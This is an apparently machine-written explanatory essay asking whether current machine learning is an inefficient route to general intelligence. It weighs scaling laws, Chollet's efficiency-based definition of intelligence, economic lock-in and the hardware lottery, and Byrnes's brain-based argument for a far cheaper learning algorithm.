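# Is current machine learning an inefficient path to general intelligence, and could a radically different approach match it?

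## What the question asks and how efficiency is measured

In machine learning, a program acquires its abilities from examples or from trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all leading AI systems are large neural networks that learn by gradient descent from very large amounts of data and then undergo reinforcement learning. These systems hold conversations, write software and solve hard problems in mathematics. Their makers hope that the same methods will lead to general intelligence, the ability to learn and carry out nearly any cognitive task that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Some researchers think these methods use far more computing power and data than intelligence requires, and that a very different kind of system could do as well or far better. Others think that abandoning current methods would set AI back by years and make it much less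 capable.

### How current systems are made

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers that stand for the input, such as the pixels of a picture or the word fragments of a text (tokens), pass through layers of simple units. Every connection between units multiplies the number passing along it by an adjustable value, called a weight or parameter. With random weights the output is noise. To improve it, the training program compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a single number that grows with the error. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The program moves every weight a small step downhill:

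new weight = old weight − step size × slope

This process is called gradient descent. Over hundreds of thousands of these steps, the network learns to detect features that no programmer specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image model, early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Most leading systems arrange their layers in a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism weights each part of the input by its relevance to the token being processed.

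Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces whole answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more probable. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, an automatic check of the result. Many models also learn at this stage to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which takes more computation at the time of use but lets them solve harder problems.

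The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such system in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, the active parameters, to process each token. It was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which puts the compute for pretraining at roughly 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek then trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, and taught a single model to imitate them all. The company estimated that the resulting model trailed the best closed models by three to six months.

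Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Firms accept the bill partly because they can forecast what it buys. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to smaller training runs, that predicts a model's error from its compute, data or size. In a simple form:

loss = floor + a ÷ computeᵇ

The floor is the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, an illustrative value, ten times the compute removes about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor, so the gains are dependable but take a lot of compute. Each curve describes one method. An influential 2020 study plotted different curves for two kinds of network, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 1*. A different learning algorithm might follow a much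 steeper curve.

### Four kinds of efficiency

A claim that this process is inefficient is vague unless it specifies which resource is wasted. Research effort is the work people do to discover a method and get it working. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to bring one system to a given level of skill. Data is the amount of text, or the number of attempts, that the learner needs to reach that level. A learner that needs little data is called sample-efficient. Inference compute is the computation needed each time the finished system is used.

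Suppose two teams build programs to identify birds from recordings of their song. One team trains a neural network. The other writes a program that, for each new recording, searches a vast number of possible descriptions of the song's structure until it finds one that fits. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Trained network | Search program |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 3 people for 4 months, using published parts | 10 people for 15 years |
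| Training compute | 500 chip-hours | none |
| Data | 2 million labelled recordings | 40 recordings per species |
| Running cost | 0.01 seconds per bird | 20 minutes per bird |

For a rare bird with forty known recordings, only the search program is useful. For a phone app with a million requests a day, the search program is impractical because it would need about 333,000 chip-hours daily, while the network would need fewer than three. A funder choosing between the two teams at the outset would have backed the network because of the fifteen years, whatever the merits of the finished programs.

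Real systems make similar trades. In texts a million tokens long, DeepSeek's redesign of attention cut the arithmetic for each new token to 27 per cent of its predecessor's and the working memory to 10 per cent, but pretraining still took 33 trillion tokens. The cost of a model also depends on which expenses are counted. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning an earlier DeepSeek model in this way, but that excludes the student's pretraining and the full cost of making the teacher. Because distillation needs a stronger teacher, it cannot by itself push the frontier forward.

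### Efficiency as part of the goal

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats efficiency as part of intelligence itself, not only as a measure of the resources needed to achieve it. Chollet, then at Google, objected to judging AI by its skill at chosen tasks. A developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge to build in by hand, can make a system as skilled as they like at one game without making it able to cope with a new one. A person who plays chess well must have used some general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a strong chess program need not have any such ability.

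Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it started with, what it experienced and how far the tasks depart from its training. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions, weighted by the value of each task and by the chance that training brings the system to the required skill. Chollet expresses everything except skill in terms of the lengths of computer programs. Let H be the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of H that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience is the relevant information that was new to the system at each step of training, summed over all steps and again divided by H. Generalisation difficulty is the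 fraction of H still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. If behaviour that sufficed in training also suffices in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing. No algorithm can compute H in general, so the formula serves as a guide for designing tests.

If two learners reach equal skill from equally small priors, but one needs a thousand times as much relevant experience, that learner is roughly a thousandth as intelligent by this measure. Being able to buy the extra data does not close the gap. However, the measure is more lenient towards large models than it may seem, because it counts only information relevant to the task, and most of a 33-trillion-token training set is irrelevant to any given puzzle. The formula does not include compute. Chollet lists the computation needed for training and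 for running, along with time, energy and risk, but not research effort, as further kinds of efficiency that could be added.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds this idea into its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and it compares the number of moves a system needs with the number people need. An earlier report from the foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. That is fair if efficiency means needing little experience, but the test doesn't count reasoning between moves, so a system may use enormous compute on every move and still count as efficient.

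Others object to the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts comparisons with human efficiency as useful evidence but rejects them as a norm of good reasoning. Chollet himself never claimed that his definition was the only correct one. These objections count against treating efficiency as the whole of intelligence, but sample efficiency in the finished system is still part of general intelligence on almost any definition. A system that has to handle unfamiliar tasks will often meet some for which few examples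 exist, and no budget can buy the missing data. Efficiency in building the system, however, is a matter of cost.

### Two claims that can come apart

Critics of the current paradigm tend to claim both that it uses many more resources than necessary (Claim A) and that a radically different path could at least match it (Claim B).

Current machine learning may be inefficient even if no radically different approach could match it, because the waste may lie in details that ordinary engineering can remove. *EMO* (2026) made three modest changes to the architecture of an open model called OLMoE. After training on one trillion tokens, the modified model consistently outperformed the original, which had trained on five trillion tokens of the same data. The original run had therefore used more tokens than necessary, and a slightly better neural network removed that waste. It is also possible that a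 radically different system could reach the same ability with the same resources, in which case an alternative would exist even though current machine learning was not inefficient by comparison.

Claim B also requires that a suitable method exists, that people can find it, and that they make it competitive in time. Evidence that such a method exists is only weak support for the other two requirements. Byrnes is confident that one exists, but he compares the search for it to trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize, even though its proof may turn out to be elegant.

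In debates about AI safety, a system is "competitive" if it is nearly as efficient as any other AI system that people could build at the time. The term is used this way in the long disagreement between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Paul Christiano over whether to build AI from understood principles. The standard rises as AI improves, so a rival that matches the models of 2026 in 2032 is not competitive if the models of 2032 are much better. A young method must also improve while funding goes elsewhere, and even Byrnes expects the next paradigm to struggle for attention and revenue until it does things that language models cannot.

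### How different is radically different?

Proposals for change range from modest to total. The mildest change the architecture, the structure of the network, but keep the same kind of training. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, keeps the transformer but replaces its attention mechanism. It also changes the optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights, but still trains every weight by gradient descent. *Think Twice* (2026), a single researcher's report on two small models, goes somewhat further. The models combine attention with Mamba-2, a component that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back over all of it, and they pass each token through the network twice. The larger model ranked seventh of 17 by average score on 40 benchmarks, with about a twelfth of the median training data of the rivals that disclose theirs. These figures are the researcher's own,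 and a ranking of finished models cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the choice of data.

A new training objective changes what the weights are adjusted to achieve. The main experiment in *EMO* compares two networks with identical architectures that differ only in their training objective, to get separable modules to form inside the network. More ambitious proposals would have a network predict how actions change the world instead of predicting text. These systems usually learn by gradient descent too.

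A sharper break would be to replace gradient descent itself with a new learning rule. Under one candidate, each connection changes according to nearby activity, as many neuroscientists believe synapses do. Byrnes's "brain-like AGI", which would use the learning algorithms of the human brain, probably belongs here. At the far end are systems with no trained core, whose ability comes from search or explicit reasoning. Such systems exist, at least on a small scale. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner of a 2020 contest on Chollet's original puzzles searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations and got about 20 per cent of the private test right.

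Many of the proposed alternatives to today's AI keep gradient descent, so their successes are weak evidence that AI can do without it. Models that reason at length before answering are still transformers trained by gradient descent, so they extend the current paradigm, although the ARC Prize Foundation describes them as a second scaling paradigm after pretraining. Counting each such extension as a new paradigm would make Claim B true almost by definition.

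### What turns on the answer

Forecasters care about efficiency because the cost of the best method affects when general AI arrives, how abruptly it arrives and who could build it. If the cheapest workable method resembles the present one, only the few organisations that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more will be able to build it, and forecasters will get some warning from scaling curves. Byrnes instead guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take something like one consumer gaming graphics card. He expects that once the method became known, tens of thousands of actors could use it to train superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks the new method would go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps in almost no time. He says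 this will happen in "probably 5–25 years", but adds that nobody really knows.

These numbers are one researcher's unusual judgement. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If his own view is right, though, a government that knew the location of every giant data centre and the code running in it would be only marginally safer.

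## The view that deep learning won partly through circumstance

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has beaten its main rivals. How strongly this suggests that no radically different method could match it depends on how fair the contest was. If researchers had developed every approach with equal effort, on machines equally suited to each, the winner would probably be the best. Critics argue that the contest was unequal because neural networks owe their breakthrough to chips that engineers had designed for video games, and each success since then has made it more expensive to try anything else. They borrow this argument from economics, where economists have stated precisely and long disputed the claim that an early lead can settle a contest.

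### Arthur's model of an early lead

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the claim its standard form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time. Each takes whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of them (type R) have a natural preference for A and half (type S) for B, and nobody can foresee the order in which they arrive. Under increasing returns, every adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next adopter, for instance because users discover faults and engineers fix them. With invented numbers, the payoffs might be:

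| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of A) | 8 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of B) |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of A) | 10 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of B) |

If the first arrival is of type R, she compares 10 with 8 and takes A. If the second is of type S, he compares 8.1 with 10 and takes B. While the two technologies stay close, everyone follows their own taste, so the lead wanders up and down like the score in a game of coin tossing. A type R adopter will abandon A only when

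8 + 0.1 × (adopters of B) > 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of A)

that is, when B leads by more than 20. At a lead of exactly 20 the payoffs tie. Suppose that adopters then still follow their taste. At 21, type R adopters take B, as type S adopters were doing anyway. Every later arrival now chooses B, the lead can only grow, and A never gains another user. The same happens in reverse if A gets 21 ahead. A random walk between two such barriers must hit one of them eventually, and with these numbers it takes 441 adopters on average.

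*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* points out that its mathematics is that of the gambler's ruin problem, in which a player bets until he is rich or ruined. If technology A leads by x, its chance of winning the whole market is (x + 21) ÷ 42. At the start, when x is zero, that chance is one half. A lucky run that puts A ten ahead raises it to 74 per cent, although A is no better than before.

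With diminishing returns, by contrast, a leading technology becomes less attractive as it spreads, so adopters turn to its competitor and the two end up sharing the market regardless of early events. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites.

In the symmetrical example above, nobody loses much because A and B are equally good. But a market can also end up with the worse option. Suppose all adopters are of type R, and each adoption improves A by 0.1 but would improve B by 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after her. After a hundred adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next adopter. B would be worth 38 if the same hundred people had chosen it, but undeveloped it is worth only 8, so the next adopter chooses A too. A small subsidy for B would not change this, because it would have to cover a gap of 12 that widens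 with every adoption. Luck plays no part in this loss, since A would win every time. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur distinguishes randomness, which makes the winner hard to predict, from unequal rates of improvement, which can make the worse option win.

In the model, early accidents matter most when each adoption greatly helps the next and the options start out nearly level. If 55 per cent of adopters naturally prefer A and the gain per adopter is 0.1, A wins about 98.5 per cent of the time. If the gain is 1, a lead of three adopters is enough for lock-in, and A's chance of winning drops to about 65 per cent.

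The model simplifies by assuming that nobody owns or promotes either technology and that adopters do not try to guess which will prevail. Arthur expected such guesses to make lock-in worse, because the belief that one technology will win can make it win. He also noted that both technologies can survive if the gains from further adoption run out at some level, an exception that matters for AI.

### Keyboards, engines and reactors

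Arthur thought that real lock-in usually starts with a sensible decision. Engineers adopt a technology that suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, too many people and machines depend on it to switch. His main example was the QWERTY keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes found that his typewriter jammed when the keys were in alphabetical order, so he rearranged them to make the typing bars come up from different directions in most words. Remington built about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in 1932, never displaced QWERTY, although Arthur cites it as reportedly 35 per cent faster.

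The economic historian Paul David made the keyboard example famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). According to AcaWiki's summary, he argued that the spread of touch typing had locked in QWERTY despite better alternatives. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account for years, including in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They accepted that the past influences the future but rejected the stronger claim that it traps markets in choices that no longer make sense.

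Later evidence partly supported them. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concluded that the layout was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have found in 1873. That defends Sholes's design, but it also fits Arthur's account, in which a sound choice persists after the reasons for it are gone. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, reports that a 2009 laboratory experiment on competing products by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product.

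Other cases depend less on customers' habits. Arthur argued that petrol cars beat steam cars in North America because one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead between 1896 and 1898, when large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds were choosing which engine to use. He cited a 1970 NASA study that found a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. But a design study can't settle how either engine would have developed over seventy years of competition. Robin Cowan's 1990 study of nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI. Cowan held that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, were inferior to some other designs and came to dominate largely because the US Navy had developed them for submarines. By the time civilian rivals were ready, heavy early spending had already paid for years of engineering on light water.

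Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), sorted path dependence into three degrees to try to establish what can be concluded from examples of it. Monotonous Menagerie (2011), a blog of reading notes, summarises the three. In first-degree path dependence, the starting point affects the outcome but nothing is lost, as when a country drives on the left. In the second degree, people regret the outcome and would find it costly to change, but they could not have chosen better given what they knew at the time. In the third degree, the outcome is inefficient and people could remedy it but don't. Only the third is a failure in the economists' sense, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions".

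### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) brought this style of argument to AI. Hooker, then at Google, uses the term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than other ideas. She argues that an idea needs several things to go right at once and can fail if any one of them is missing. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837, but he could not get parts made precisely enough, and others rediscovered his main concepts a century later.

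Her main example of an idea that lost is the neural network itself. Researchers invented backpropagation, which computes the slopes that gradient descent needs, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small pattern detectors, date from 1982, and a team led by Yann LeCun trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Deep networks took about three more decades to gain general acceptance.

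Hooker blames the delay largely on the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU can carry out almost any sequence of instructions, but it handles them more or less one after another and must fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which involves many independent multiplications and additions that could all run at once. On a CPU, the channel to memory became saturated long before a deep network had finished training. Advocates of neural networks were already calling for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s. Several teams built special hardware, but without a consumer market each new version cost too much.

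Deep learning benefited from hardware developed for video games. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were built to draw images, so they perform the same simple operation on many pieces of data at once. In the 2000s researchers found that this also suited neural networks. Hooker compares two attempts at the same image-recognition task. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores, and a year later another team did it with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

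Software also affected which approaches succeeded. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic: programmers wrote knowledge as explicit rules for the machine to reason from. The field's standard languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Good software for neural networks did not begin to spread until the 2000s. Hooker concludes that symbolic AI's long popularity had a lot to do with how well it fitted the tools of the day.

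Her history is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can hide a good idea for decades. It is weaker evidence that deep learning's victory was undeserved, because she describes no method that would have beaten neural networks on different chips. In her account, the GPU removed a handicap. Symbolic AI also had its own hardware. Most of the specialised 1980s machines that were put to use, including the Connection Machine and those of Japan's fifth-generation computer project, suited logic programming, yet symbolic AI still lost its dominance. Good hardware seems closer to a necessary condition for success than a sufficient one.

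### How the lead feeds itself

Hooker's argument about the present relies on a change in the chip industry. For decades, general-purpose chips improved so fast that designing specialized ones was rarely worthwhile. As that improvement slowed, companies turned to chips built for particular tasks, and neural networks were the most important commercial task. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) reports that Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) achieved 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural-network workloads. A method that cannot use such a chip, whatever its merits, starts with an energy disadvantage of roughly that size.

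According to Hooker, a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two researchers at Google, examined the difficulty of training capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects and with the way parts make up a whole. Capsule networks use unusual operations, including one in which groups of units pass information on according to how far they agree. These operations run reasonably well on CPUs, but performance collapses on GPUs and TPUs because their makers have tuned them so heavily for matrix multiplication. A capsule network is still a neural network trained by gradient descent, so the example shows that existing systems can put even a small departure from standard designs at a disadvantage. It does not show that capsule networks would have won on better-suited chips, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded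 with different hardware.

Chips are only one source of increasing returns. *Should attention be all we need* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) adds software libraries, researchers' skills and intuitions, and the volume of published results. Researchers who try another approach have to write tools that neural-network researchers can download, work without a stock of known tricks, and are less likely to get credit. The paper calls this a very high switching cost. Benchmarks may add to it. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which the tests a field adopts and the models it favours reinforce each other.

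Fishman and Hancox-Li connect the switching cost with a problem from decision theory, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A diner can go back to a restaurant she likes or try a new one that may be worse or much better. A research field faces the same choice on a larger scale. Take an established method that gives a laboratory five useful results a year, and an unfamiliar one that would give two a year for the first five years and nine a year after that. Over a three-year grant the established method wins by 15 results to 6. Over twenty years the unfamiliar one wins by 145 to 100, so a patient funder should back it. Now suppose that everyone else is working on the established method and that their tools and discoveries add half a result to its annual yield each year. Its total over twenty years rises to 195, and even the patient funder stays put. Yet the unfamiliar method might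 have improved just as fast if the same crowd had worked on it. (The numbers are invented.)

This is Arthur's model with laboratories as the adopters. Each decision to exploit makes the next one easier to justify, and the field can converge on one approach even if nobody is short-sighted or irrational. Fishman and Hancox-Li give the example of a Bayesian method, which reasons explicitly with probabilities, built to compete with neural networks at classifying images. It might fail because the idea is bad or because its developers lack the infrastructure, intuition and community that neural network developers have, and an outside observer would have trouble telling which.

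Studies suggest that AI research has narrowed somewhat. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI preprints. They found that thematic diversity had stopped growing in the preceding years, and that work involving companies was less varied and more influential than purely academic work. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe the narrowing as two waves. Deep learning marginalised other general methods in language and vision research around 2015, and the transformer later displaced many other kinds of neural network. Neither account shows whether the narrowing was a mistake, because a field that had correctly identified the best method would also converge on it.

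### Hardware for other methods

One could test the hardware argument by building machines that suit a rival to deep learning, developing the two methods with similar effort and comparing them. One candidate is neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the way nerve cells communicate. A spiking neuron responds only when its inputs change, whereas a unit in an ordinary artificial network computes its output at every step. A spiking network can therefore be idle most of the time and use much less energy. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that researchers have proposed spiking networks as an alternative since the 1990s, and they attribute the lack of interest largely to the difficulty of running such networks on standard hardware.

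Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, proposed a more radical break in 2022, which he called "mortal computation". Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so that a trained network can run on any suitable machine, and they use energy to make every chip behave identically. Hinton suggested giving up that separation. Each network would learn to exploit the quirks of its own cheap, low-power analogue hardware, and what it had learned would die with the device. Backpropagation needs an exact description of the computation it is adjusting, which is not available for such hardware, so Hinton proposed a different learning rule, the forward-forward algorithm. On the small problems he tried, it was somewhat slower than backpropagation, and on several of them it did not generalise quite as well. He ran these experiments on conventional computers, so they did not test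 the algorithm on the hardware for which he intended it.

An unconventional chip may save power only when running a finished network. If engineers trained that network by gradient descent on GPUs, the power savings don't show that another way of learning is competitive. Showing that would require a rival method to learn on its own hardware and reach a comparable level of skill with less energy, time or data.

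Such tests are expensive. Hooker estimated that a next-generation chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, and that hardware pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years. Chips based on new materials take 10 to 20 years to develop. These costs favour methods that already have paying customers, but they are small compared with what AI companies now spend on data centres, and fields with far less money have produced specialised machines. Yazdanbakhsh cites Anton, a 2008 supercomputer designed for scientific simulation, which ran 500 times as fast as the ordinary hardware of its day. A speedup that large could make up for a great deal of past neglect of a rival method, if somebody were confident enough in the method to pay for the machine.

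Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks the hardware lottery speeds up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that work on existing machines, but may hold back ideas that do not. He says one of these may be text diffusion, in which a model starts from noise and refines a whole passage in several rounds, whereas most language models produce one token after another. He recommends designing chips in months instead of years, and giving up some efficiency to combine fixed circuits for common operations with a flexible part for new ones. But text diffusion, like the capsule network, belongs to the current paradigm, so a critic who wants to replace that paradigm has to extrapolate from this example.

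### What an unequal contest implies

Path dependence shows that the winning approach need not be the best one, but not that a better one exists. How strongly the history suggests a better alternative depends on how many serious rivals there were and how much merit counted in the selection. If neural networks had been picked from ten approaches purely by chance, the odds would be nine to one that one of the others was better. But pure chance is not a believable explanation, because neural networks went on to win in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and protein structure prediction. These wins are not independent, since they all relied on the same chips and software, but a method with no real advantage is very unlikely to have won so many.

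The degrees of path dependence help distinguish the critics' claims. If no better method was ever available, deep learning's lucky break did no harm. If a better method exists but nobody could have recognised it when GPUs became available, the outcome is regrettable but nobody made a mistake. Byrnes holds this second view. He thinks a far better algorithm exists but nobody yet knows how to write it. There would be a remediable error only if funders were passing over a method they knew to be superior and could afford to adopt. Neither Hooker nor Fishman and Hancox-Li claim to have found such an error. Hooker says she is arguing only that deep networks may not be the only way forward, not that they are the wrong one.

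AI has no proven lock-in by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, but that standard suits finished products better than research. A buyer can try two keyboards in an afternoon, whereas a learning algorithm might take ten years to develop before anyone could try it, so the field has not paid for the knowledge it would need to remedy a wrong choice of approach. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to find out whether other approaches would do better is to invest similar time and energy in them. Their reasoning is sound, but it doesn't help a funder choose among dozens of candidates. It supports spending something on exploration without giving any reason to expect a particular candidate to succeed.

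Defenders of deep learning reply more directly that it was once the outsider. Symbolic AI had the prestige, the programming languages, government projects and purpose-built machines. Later, neural networks also displaced boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, and kernel methods, which classify a new example by its similarity to known ones. In Arthur's basic model, nobody ever escapes lock-in. AI researchers have changed their main method at least once, so the barriers in their field are evidently not absolute. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that can use ever more computation win in the end, which would explain deep learning's success without luck.

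Hooker could answer that the same history supports her. Neural networks won only after decades, and only because millions of people had bought graphics chips for another purpose. The next outsider may wait longer, because the incumbents that neural networks displaced ran mostly on general-purpose machines, whereas today's incumbent runs on chips designed around it, and chipmakers have every reason to keep improving those chips for the same customers. Her forecast that returns to scale would soon disappoint has held up less well. In 2020 she compared trying to reach human intelligence by enlarging networks to building a ladder to the moon, and cited two image models, the second of which had nearly twice as many parameters but was barely more accurate (80 per cent against 78.8). Since then larger networks have learned to write software and solve hard problems in mathematics. In Arthur's terms,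 the leading technology is still producing gains, which makes it harder for rivals to catch up whether or not the lead was deserved.

Her answer is also stronger for some rival approaches than for others. Matrix multiplication is a very general operation, and any method that consists mostly of it can use the hardware that the neural-network industry has paid for. That includes new training objectives and many new learning rules. Hardware is a more serious obstacle for spiking networks and for methods that search through programs, whose computation branches irregularly and leaves parallel chips partly idle. Some ideas face no hardware obstacle. Fishman and Hancox-Li mention that real neurons transform each input before adding the inputs together, whereas artificial ones add first. Copying the biological order would often mean changing a single line of code, yet few researchers have done it,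 which Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute to a lack of interest in biological realism. Byrnes's proposal would also face no hardware obstacle if he is right that brain-like AGI could train on something like one gaming graphics card, because suitable chips would already be in millions of homes and only the algorithm would be missing.

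## The view that the brain proves a far cheaper learning algorithm exists

Deep learning could have won an unequal contest even if no better algorithm existed. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, thinks the human brain proves that one does. *Foom & Doom 1* presents his argument and explains why he expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly and from a small group. He hopes researchers will keep failing to find the algorithm until someone knows how to make it safe.

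### From the cortex to a "simple(ish) core"

Byrnes thinks a general AI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He compares current systems to people who could do only parts of such a project and needed angels to hand out tasks and keep everything on course. Real people can do the whole project without angels, so some algorithm can do it, and Byrnes looks for that algorithm in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.

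Byrnes claims that the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units and starting from random connections. Each unit has roughly six layers, each with its own cell types and wiring. If he is right, the same algorithm learns to see, speak and plan, and anyone who understood one unit and its connections would understand most of what makes people intelligent. *Foom & Doom 1* asserts this uniformity without arguing for it, but Byrnes says readers who reject it can apply the rest of his argument to the brain as a whole.

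Human DNA has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and that has to cover every other organ as well as the brain. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up some 2,000 times as much space at one byte each. The genome is therefore too small to contain what an adult knows and can only contain instructions for building a brain that learns. Byrnes infers that these instructions must be fairly simple.

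The learning algorithm also has to be general. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people used one brain design to invent farming, science, computers and rockets. None of these is directly connected to survival on the African savannah, so natural selection cannot have prepared people for each one. Byrnes sees the same generality in individuals. A person controlling an unfamiliar robot gets much better within a few hours, without a research project to adapt the brain to the machine. Byrnes expects one AI design to learn each new use for itself, whereas most forecasters expect engineers, or AI systems doing engineers' work, to develop AI for each use.

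He concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains to be found and that language models lack it. He thinks their developers compensate with enormous amounts of computation and "schlep", the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's word for laborious research and development.

The brain proves that a compact recipe plus experience can produce general intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that the recipe is very different from deep learning. Language models also have a short recipe, since the code that defines and trains one is far shorter than the genome. One reader of Byrnes's essay cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning has already discovered many of the principles the cortex uses. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that because the brain is a neural network, general AI will very likely use neural networks too, and probably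 deep learning.

Byrnes cites the way children handle language as evidence of a real difference between brains and artificial networks. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one. A language model trained on nothing grammatical would never do that, he says, because it learns by imitation. But that is a limit of imitation, and artificial networks can learn in other ways. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained small neural networks to cooperate in a simulated world, and the networks developed a simple language of their own without any human text.

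### The estimates and their support

Byrnes estimates that training a human-level system on his single gaming graphics card would take a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He uses GPT-4 for comparison, which OpenAI trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, and to get from random connections to the level of an adult human in perhaps a couple of weeks. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At that rate ten of them would take a little over three weeks, which is roughly consistent with his guess.

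However, he gives almost no argument for them. He says they rest largely on his opinions about what the brain computes and how, and leaves their defence to an earlier essay. A rough figure in the comments for a brain's lifetime computation is 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times his estimate for training. He points out that a different algorithm can follow a different scaling curve, so today's curves cannot rule out a method that needs much less compute, but this gives no reason to expect a thousandfold reduction rather than a tenfold one. He also declines to argue for his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them.

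He argues that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive result from superintelligence. The count starts only when the new method does something that clearly points towards general intelligence, such as contributing to AI research or opening up a large new market. Reaching that point could take decades. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same stretch of progress.

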